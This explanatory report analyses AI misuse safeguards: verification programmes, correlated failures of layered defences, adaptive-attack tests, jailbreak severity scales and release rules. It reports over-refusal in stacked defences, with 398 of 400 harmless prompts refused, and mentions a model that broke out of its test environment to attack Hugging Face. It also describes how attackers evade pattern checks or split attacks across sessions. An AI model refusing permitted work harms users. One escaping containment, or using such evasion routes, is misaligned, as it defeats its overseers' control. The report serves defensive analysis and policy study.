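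Anthropic says applicants must prove their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they have the security controls required for their level. In an email that Fintable (2026) posted, the company's safeguards team says that ransomware development stays blocked for verified users and that they may still run into false positives, which they can report for review. Verification therefore reduces the burden on legitimate users but doesn't remove it, and part of what remains is the application itself.

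Waiting times vary. An earlier version of the programme's help page said that Anthropic aimed to decide within two business days. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described a researcher whom the programme approved three hours after the safeguards blocked them. A short wait matters little to someone planning next month's test, but even three hours could be too long during an attack, so a security team that might need the looser safeguards has to apply beforehand.

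The newsletter suggested that early approvals went to people with public work tied to a particular organisation, such as published research, conference talks or a firm with customers. This is a guess based on a few cases, but if it is right, the checks favour people who already have a reputation over those trying to build one. A student at the cyber-defence competition would have an honest purpose but perhaps no publications or employer.

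Some customers also had to choose between verification and keeping their data off Anthropic's servers. An early Anthropic application form, *Cyber Use Case*, listed organisations with zero data retention agreements, under which the company doesn't keep their requests, as ineligible. A hospital or bank could have strong reasons both to test its defences and to keep the results private.

Anthropic is trying to ease that conflict with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system in which customers keep the monitoring records in cloud storage they control. By default, the customer's own staff do any human review. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in stages from autumn 2026 and said eligible customers could meanwhile use Fable 5.1 without data retention. But the system suits large organisations with staff who can review records. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that sells access to Claude,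 Anthropic offers the cybersecurity programme only to customers who have Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

Biologists have fewer options. When Anthropic expanded its support for scientists, it said it would limit biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models while it worked with the US government on a programme for more capable ones. The Life Sciences Verification Program has since enrolled its first participants, who can use Mythos 5.1 for professional research with the safeguards in other fields still in place. Scientists outside the programme still get answers from a weaker model, which may be enough for much of their work but not for the hardest problems.

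Access can also depend on nationality and location. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, it was available only to a set of US organisations, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit more American and foreign partners. A hospital in Kenya may run the same vulnerable software as one in Ohio, but proving its identity would not have got it access at launch. Some defenders can benefit from the model without direct access through Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code and suggest repairs and is available to all Enterprise customers. It doesn't help those who need to test an exploit or can't afford an Enterprise plan.

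The technology blogger George Liu enrolled in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme and applied to Anthropic's programme. He calls the two similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. His experience suggests that an independent user can get into OpenAI's programme, but one person's comparison can't establish that the two companies turn away the same people. Someone who works with both companies' models has to go through two sets of checks, since neither company's approval changes the other's classifiers.

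## Whether layers of safeguards add up, and whether they justify riskier releases

Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with refusal training, classifiers and searches of past use, and said that none is a perfect defence alone but that together they make the model very difficult to misuse. On this reasoning, even a weak safeguard is worth having if it catches some of what the others miss. It adds less when it tends to fail on the same attempts as the others.

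### The arithmetic of overlapping failures

Suppose three layers each miss 20% of harmful attempts, and an attempt succeeds only if all three miss it. If their failures are independent, 0.8% of attempts get through (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three miss the same attempts, 20% get through and two of the layers add nothing. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together.

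Most real layers fall somewhere in between. For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share that both miss is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. If each layer misses 20%, together they miss 4% when ρ is 0, 12% when it is 0.5 and 20% when it is 1.

A few attempts that are hard for every layer to catch can cause most of the overlap in what the layers miss. Suppose one attempt in ten is disguised well enough to get past every layer, and each layer independently misses 11% of the rest. Each layer then misses about 20% of all attempts, but three together miss about 10%, roughly 13 times the 0.8% expected from multiplying their miss rates. Adding a fourth or fifth layer couldn't bring the combined miss rate below 10%.

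Extra layers can also block more harmless requests, because any one of them can stop a request. The table compares one safeguard with three equally good ones, using the invented values from the earlier discussion of a safeguard's net value.

| | One layer | Three layers, independent mistakes | Three layers, identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts missed | 20% | 0.8% | 20% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 1% | about 3% | 1% |
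| Net value | $1.5 million | minus $2.5 million | $1.5 million |

If the layers make mistakes independently, the two extra layers prevent about $1 million more harm but cost legitimate users nearly $5 million more. They would be worth adding only if the average attempt did more than about $51,000 of harm, rather than the $10,000 in the example. Independence therefore increases both the harm that layers prevent and the burden they place on legitimate users.

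### How much real layers overlap

Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models existed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Programmers with similar training had made similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of the task.

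Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found a similar pattern in checks on AI agents, which can take actions such as deleting a database. One check used 174 fixed rules to look for patterns in the text of a proposed action, and the others used language models as judges. Of 560 actions that should have been stopped, the rules missed 13.4% and one judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that multiplying their miss rates predicts. But two judges that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% together, nearly five times the predicted 1.1%.

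A check's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to how much it added to the other checks. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule set's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that three judges together had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns, which alone missed 86% of the dangerous actions, caught a few that the judges had let through.

These results support combining different kinds of safeguards. So do O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, in which adding circuit breaking to data filtering made models more resistant to attacks on their internal calculations. But nobody in Yang's test rewrote an action to get past the checks. An attacker who knew the rules could avoid every pattern they match, and the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in a set of cases they weren't designed for.

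### A test of seven layers

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, August 2026) tested seven layers of safeguards against attackers that adapted to each defence. The study used 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless prompts on matching subjects. It tested two small open-weight models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, and ran each automated attack three times. The table gives the results for Vicuna.

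| Layer | First attacker succeeds | Second attacker succeeds | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Filter for improbable wording | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Filter for unusual tokens | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Probe early in the model | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Probe in the middle of the model | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Majority vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% | 20% |
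| Standing instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Guard model (a separate classifier) | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The standing instruction prevented nothing against the first attacker, yet it led the model to refuse 39% of the harmless prompts. A developer who tested only against this attacker would remove it. But it was the most effective layer against the second attacker, which made about one-thirtieth as many attempts.

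The guard model did nearly the opposite, stopping almost everything from the first attacker and very little from the second. With the guard, 81% of the second attacker's attempts failed, which Alotaibi and Ahmed cite in its defence, but 78% failed with no safeguard. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the guard, because attackers facing a defence started from prompts already tuned against the unprotected model. Still, a developer can't choose its attackers, so this reversal is a good reason to keep a layer that looks redundant in one test.

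Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured how much the layers' failures overlapped against the first attacker. Excluding the guard model, the correlation between any two layers' failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a similar correlation, 0.62. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, and this accounted for about 71% of the overlap between layers. The study therefore doesn't establish that any two defences share a weakness beyond this effect. But multiplying the layers' miss rates still overstates the protection, because the failures coincide whatever the cause.

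Without the guard model, the other six layers together stopped fewer attacks than their separate results suggested. The first attacker succeeded 57% of the time against them, while counting only the requests that had got past every layer separately would have predicted 47%. The best of the six allowed 65% on its own, so adding the other five lowered the success rate by only about seven points. With the guard model included, the attacker succeeded 2% of the time, too close to the 3% against the guard alone to tell whether the other layers helped.

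All seven layers together refused 83 of the 100 harmless prompts, including 23 that no layer had refused on its own. These extra refusals occurred because some layers alter the prompt or the answer that other layers then examine. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts designed to test for unnecessary refusals, the system refused 398.

These rates don't apply to a current commercial system. The models were small and old, each attack used a single message, and Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled the layers from published methods without tuning them to work together. Anthropic's latest published classifiers refused only a tiny share of real traffic. The study still gives a strong reason to test the whole system, because testing the layers separately underestimated both successful attacks and wrong refusals.

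### When more layers are the wrong choice

In the forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) argued that layers of safeguards are less useful against an intelligent attacker than against accidents. An accident gets through only if the gaps in every layer happen to line up, whereas an attacker can look for a route through them. A skilled enough attacker might get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort, as a state hacking team can with a stack of consumer security products. In that case, it would be better to build one very strong layer.

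OscarD also argued that each new layer makes the whole defence harder to understand and adds interactions that an attacker could exploit. Interactions between layers caused the 23 extra refusals in Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, though there they harmed legitimate users.

The best reply came from another commenter, zeshen, who wrote that safety engineers use defence in depth because even a barrier that seems excellent can fail, so they put another behind it. They don't see this as choosing between many weak barriers and one strong one. OscarD answered that budgets are limited, so a developer still has to decide whether to strengthen one layer or pay for more.

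Suppose the same money buys either one layer that misses 2% of attempts or three that each miss 20%. The three are better if their failures are independent, because together they miss 0.8%. They are much worse if one attempt in ten gets past all three. But the 2% is an estimate too, and if someone finds a universal jailbreak for the single layer, there is no other layer to stop the attack. zeshen's point is therefore strongest where a developer's estimates are least reliable, and OscarD's is strongest where the proposed backup analyzes the same text in much the same way as the first layer. Monitoring an account over several weeks is a more promising backup for a classifier than a second classifier, because it uses information that a single conversation doesn't contain. It can also raise an alarm after an attack has begun, which OscarD accepts as a benefit of layers that can't stop an attack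 outright.

Dung and Mai reach a similar conclusion about alignment techniques, which are meant to keep AI systems themselves from causing harm. They argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. They also argue that if techniques share most of their failures, developers should be more cautious about releasing systems that could cause a catastrophe.

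### When safeguards are the reason for a release

If a developer releases a model only because it has safeguards, the realistic alternative is delaying or restricting the release, not releasing the same model without safeguards. The harms the safeguards fail to stop then count against the decision to release.

Anthropic's account of Fable 5 fits this description. The company knew that its wide safety margin would frustrate users, but accepted more false positives "in the interest of making the model's other capabilities widely available." Anthropic could have restricted the release instead, since it was already limiting Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners.

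Fable 5's false positives seem less serious when its public release is compared with a restricted one. Users whose requests are blocked still get Opus 4.8, which is what they could have used if Fable 5 had stayed private. But the comparison also removes most of the credit for the attacks that the classifiers stop. Anthropic presumably wouldn't have offered the public an unguarded Fable 5, so it can't claim to have prevented the harm that such a model would have done. The net benefit of the public release is then the benefit of wider access, minus any harm that attackers do with Fable 5 and couldn't have done with other tools.

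Better safeguards can also lead a developer to release a more dangerous model. Suppose a developer faces 1,000 harmful attempts and will accept $2 million of expected harm. With one layer that misses 20% of attempts, it can release a model that does an average of $10,000 of harm each time an attempt gets through. If it adds two similar layers and multiplies the three miss rates, it calculates that only 0.8% of attempts will get through, so it can release a model that does an average of $250,000 of harm each time. Its estimate of the expected harm is still $2 million, but if one attempt in ten gets past every layer, the true figure is about $25 million.

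OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra both a general release and a restricted one. On September 1, 2026, it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, which it then judged sufficient.

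Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra would go first to selected organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for security work, and within days to paying ChatGPT users and developers. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the model was limited to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security, and that its safeguards blocked the creation of exploits. At first, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use the model for the most advanced cyber work. Like Anthropic, OpenAI expected its safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run.

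OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's leadership drew on an internal report on the safeguards when deciding they were sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI also relied on having several layers. In biology, it is less concerned about a single answer getting past one layer, because it hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help. Its cybersecurity threat model includes people who combine permitted steps across several sessions and accounts. Layers that each judge one request at a time could all miss such an attack.

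OpenAI ran the system card's jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in use, so the tests don't settle how well the layers work together. Outsiders can't safely multiply those results by a classifier's miss rate to estimate how often an attack would get past both, for the reasons Alotaibi and Ahmed's test illustrates.

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research, to a small group of vetted customers. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, OpenAI says the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The company reported 304 critical findings to the kernel's maintainers, with proposed fixes. Outsiders have verified little of this. If it is accurate,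 defenders can get much of the security benefit from a restricted release, so the case for giving Astra to everyone rests mainly on its uses outside security.

### Whether safeguards breed false confidence

Some people worry that safeguards make developers, customers or regulators careless, but they support this mostly with argument rather than evidence. OscarD suggests that AI safety researchers who find the central problem too hard might build many smaller defences instead, but gives no example of anyone doing so. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that practical guidance recommends stacking defences on the explicit assumption that their mistakes are probably uncorrelated, which they say nobody had tested for any pair of safeguards. This is evidence that specialists hold an untested belief, but not that the belief led anyone to release a riskier model.

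Developers' conduct is mixed evidence of complacency. OpenAI delayed Astra to improve its safeguards, which doesn't look complacent. Fortune (2026) reported that the company didn't learn of its models' attack on Hugging Face until a week after it occurred. This suggests OpenAI trusted its test environment too much, but the model that broke out was running without its usual guardrails, so confidence in those guardrails can't explain the failure. Anthropic's failure to run its biological-weapons classifiers on contractor chats could reflect misplaced trust in its other protections or an oversight.

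The US government's order against Fable 5 is a counterexample to the claim that safeguards give regulators false confidence, since Anthropic's description of its safeguards failed to reassure the officials involved. Customers with false confidence would relax their own precautions because the model has safeguards. A researcher could test for this by checking whether companies that adopt a model with safeguards become slower to patch their software, or spend less on email filtering, than similar companies that don't.

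## How rating schemes and rules measure a safeguard

After the dispute over Fable 5, AI developers began writing common rules for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The two scales they have published rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do. Under company safety frameworks and the European Union's code of practice, the decision to release a model depends mostly on how much risk remains, so a safeguard can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

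### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score each jailbreak on four axes.

Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, such as vulnerability scanners and public exploit kits. The top score of 4 is for output that could have severe consequences and either matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up. The score is lower if the model produces many answers but only a few work, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick them out.

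Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.

Ease of weaponisation is how little effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. A jailbreak that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low, and one that works on the first or second try scores high. Only skill with language models counts here. Hacking skill falls under capability gain, so a jailbreak can be very useful to hackers but still hard to use.

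Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets zero.

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which can go up but not down. Anthropic gives several reasons for raising it. The model may have produced something severe in itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The developer may have no quick way to fix the jailbreak, or the jailbreak may become much more dangerous when combined with others.

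If capability gain is zero, however, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Without this rule, a public, effortless technique that works on every kind of task could get a high rating, with full marks on three axes, even if it gave attackers nothing they lacked. The rule also makes mathematical sense on a scale where each step multiplies the seriousness. Adding scores on such a scale is like multiplying the underlying quantities, and a product is zero whenever one factor is zero.

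*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is a CJS-4. Getting a model to demonstrate SQL injection, an attack that sends unauthorised commands to a database through a web form, is a CJS-0 when the method comes from common tutorials.

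Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, to show how a rating depends on the date. When the flaw became public in December 2021, a jailbroken model that could find it would have given an attacker something that, Anthropic assumes, no other tool offered. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour provides no capability gain and is rated CJS-0.

The rule is sometimes less clearly right than it is in this example. Many organisations have repaired Log4Shell since 2021, so finding it is also less harmful now. The rule is harder to defend when other models have learned to find a flaw but the owners of the affected systems have not yet repaired it. An attacker could do as much damage with the flaw as before, but the rating would still fall to zero.

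### The Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers only cybersecurity. The Forum plans to test it on different jailbreaks and is accepting comments until December 21, according to Kumari in *Explained*. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

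The framework has four scores, each from zero to three, that closely match Anthropic's axes. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity. Ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The framework adds severity and likelihood to give a final rating from low to critical.

| Score | Zero | Three |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
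| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person must steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Requires heavy spending, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Tom's Hardware gives the example of a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic. Criminals already sell such attacks, so a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it only lets the model produce a comparable one. It would score higher if the model produced a better attack than an attacker could buy. The Forum says a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and that developers should handle it through their ordinary policies and security practices.

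The Forum's version differs most clearly from Anthropic's draft in how capability gain affects the other scores. In the draft, a zero for capability gain ends the scoring, and assessors can choose to raise a rating that seems too low. In the Forum's version, a low capability gain limits how high the rating can go, and a high one sets a minimum rating.

The definition of the top score has also changed. Anthropic reserves it for expert-level help with severe consequences, while the Forum compares the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards. Under the Forum's definition, a jailbreak that fully unlocks a model slightly better than existing tools could get the same score of three as one that fully unlocks a far more dangerous model. The scope score is similarly coarse at the top, because a technique that works for two unrelated kinds of attack gets the same score as one that works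 for all kinds.

To compare the two schemes, suppose a specialist spends months and a large computing budget making a guarded model find one unknown, critical flaw in a popular email server. No other tool can find the flaw. The technique works on nothing else, an expert has to guide the model throughout, and the specialist tells only the developer.

| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's framework |
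|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4, the maximum | 3, if the model works as well as it would unguarded |
| Breadth or scope | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of weaponisation or deployment | Low | 0 |
| Discoverability or ease of discovery | 0 | 0 |
| What keeps the rating from being too low | The assessor may raise it, because the flaw is severe in itself | The high capability gain sets a minimum |

Simply adding up its scores would put this jailbreak near the bottom of both scales. It gets only 3 out of 12 under the Forum's framework, although the flaw could expose millions of mailboxes. Both schemes can correct for this, but the Forum's does so automatically, while Anthropic's does so only if someone decides to apply the correction. If a free tool could find the same flaw a year later, capability gain would drop to zero under both schemes, even if half the world's email servers still had the flaw.

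### A baseline that keeps rising

Both schemes assume that how much a failure matters depends on what it adds to the tools already available. This applies the marginal-risk argument to a single jailbreak, and it is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. By Anthropic's account, the technique Amazon found would have been rated CJS-0, which would have removed much of the reason for the new classifier.

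The objection is that the baseline rises with almost every release. Suppose a jailbroken model adds $10 million a year of expected harm to what attackers could do before, and each of the next four models adds another $10 million. Each jailbreak is measured only against the models that came before it, so each is rated as adding $10 million a year, even though by the fifth model attackers can do $50 million more harm a year than they could at the start.

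A company's own products can raise the baseline too. The weaker models that Anthropic cited in defence of Fable 5 included some of its own. If the baseline includes every widely available model, each release by any company makes the next jailbreak look less serious. A developer with careless safeguards also lowers the ratings of jailbreaks of its competitors' models, because attackers can use its model instead.

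The ratings are still suitable for deciding what to repair, but these limits make them a poor measure of whether the industry's safeguards as a whole are keeping up. Assessors could address this by scoring each jailbreak a second time against the tools available on a fixed date. Developers would use the first score to judge how urgent a repair is, and the second would track how much more attackers can do than before.

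Another weakness of Anthropic's draft is that the top score for capability gain depends on whether a jailbreak helps people who already know the field. A jailbreak that lets 10,000 amateurs do what a few hundred professionals can do now might cause more harm than one that saves the professionals some time. The draft partly accounts for this, since Mitchell says a technique can also count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or money an attack requires.

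### Who wrote the scales

The companies whose models would be rated helped write the rules. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's partners in drafting its scale include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Frontier Model Forum's congressional testimony, the Forum's director described it as an "industry-supported non-profit" with six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar but found no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the second.

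*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues that such a scale will face the same doubts as a software company's ratings of its own flaws. It would prefer that an independent body maintain the scale, and suggests OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards, as the most natural choice. OWASP is developing AIVSS, a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of AIVSS, as he acknowledges, and so are representatives of Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Moving the scale to OWASP would bring in more outsiders, including people from government agencies and banks, but the rated companies would still have a say.

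Who scores a jailbreak matters more than who wrote the scale. Capability gain carries the most weight, and measuring it requires testing what other models and tools can do. A developer can make a jailbreak of its own model look minor by choosing easy tests, such as flaws that are already public. In the dispute over Fable 5, officials believed that the bypass had unlocked the model's full cyber abilities, which would score a three for capability gain under the Forum's framework. Anthropic believed it had unlocked nothing new, which would score a zero. Either scale would have made clear that the two sides disagreed about a fact that an independent tester could check, though neither would have settled the argument.

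### Lessons from rating software flaws

Anthropic modelled its draft on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. An article in Resilient Cyber argues that CVSS gave security teams a common language but failed as a guide to what to fix. A CVSS base score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The article cites research in which choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. It also reports that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, no longer uses the scores to set federal repair deadlines and has adopted a decision process that accounts for more context.

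The jailbreak scales have similar gaps. None of their axes covers whether attackers are already using a technique, which a developer could partly learn from its monitoring. They also omit what the model is connected to. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is a very different event in a customer-service chatbot than in an AI agent that can change a company's live systems. Kumari reports a similar view from Microsoft, that people should judge an incident by its consequences and not by the jailbreak technique alone. A developer can't know every customer's set-up, so customers would have to adjust the ratings for their own. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, since most never did so for CVSS.

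One good reason to rate jailbreaks, instead of treating each one as proof that a safeguard has failed, is that preventing them all may be impossible. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber. If he is right, no developer could meet a rule that forbade all jailbreaks. But the proof doesn't establish how long a jailbreak takes to find or how much harm it allows. It applies equally to a safeguard that fails only against obscure, nearly useless techniques and to one that fails every day.

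### What the release rules require

The scales help a developer respond to one jailbreak, but developers use their safety frameworks to decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every Forum member has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The frameworks set capability thresholds, and a developer adds safeguards when a model crosses one and "could enable serious harm without them." That wording compares the model with and without safeguards. It determines when safeguards are necessary but not how good they have to be.

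Anthropic has changed the standard it sets for its safeguards. Its 2025 policy set a limit on residual risk by committing the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels." In the July 2026 version, Anthropic instead plans to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, a standard based on its own earlier safeguards.

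The difference matters when models improve. In the earlier invented example, the residual risk was $2 million. If the next model is twice as dangerous and has the same safeguard, the developer has maintained its protection, but the residual risk rises to $4 million, which would break a limit of $3 million.

OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra's safeguards sufficient for a public launch, which was closer to a test of residual risk. "Sufficient" implies a limit on the risk that remains, but without a number for that limit, outsiders can't check whether the company stayed within it.

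Developers can follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code also tends towards judging safeguards by residual risk. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample safety framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter. In the sample, the developer identifies the risks, analyses them and then decides whether they are acceptable. Under a rule like that, a developer can't defend a safeguard just by saying it is better than nothing. But the outcome depends heavily on who decides what is acceptable, and METR cautions that its sample may not follow the code in every respect.

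Reviewers have found company frameworks vague on that point. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. But it says the frameworks still have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. Without a numerical threshold, a developer can test a model and then decide that whatever risk remains is acceptable.

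*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared twelve developers' frameworks with practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. It scored them on 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%. A developer that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. Most developers could therefore improve a great deal by copying one another, but they would still fall far short of the standard the paper took from older industries. These scores measure what companies have written down, so a company with strong classifiers could score poorly because its document is thin, and one with weak classifiers could score well.

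Semafor's *View* reports that the White House has its own framework for judging models' cyber risks, which it has discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it doesn't plan to publish the details. The government has asked developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release. The column notes that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, though it suggests that there may not be much to hide yet and that the main purpose is to give the government a head start on new capabilities. While the framework stays private, the public can't tell whether officials compare a model with safeguards to the same model without them, to competing models or to a fixed limit on risk.

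A developer could also be judged by whether it left out a better safeguard that was reasonably available. FAR.AI, the research organisation that measured the cost of jailbreaking different models, proposes something close to this in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards made up of defences that other developers already use. The standard isn't law, but it is easier to apply than a limit on residual risk, because nobody has to estimate how many attackers there are or how much damage they would do. If one company can run a defence at a tolerable cost, a competitor with similar resources has little excuse for leaving it out. However, such a standard can only be as demanding as the industry's current best practice. If no developer has an effective defence against some kind of attack, they could all meet the standard and still be unsafe.
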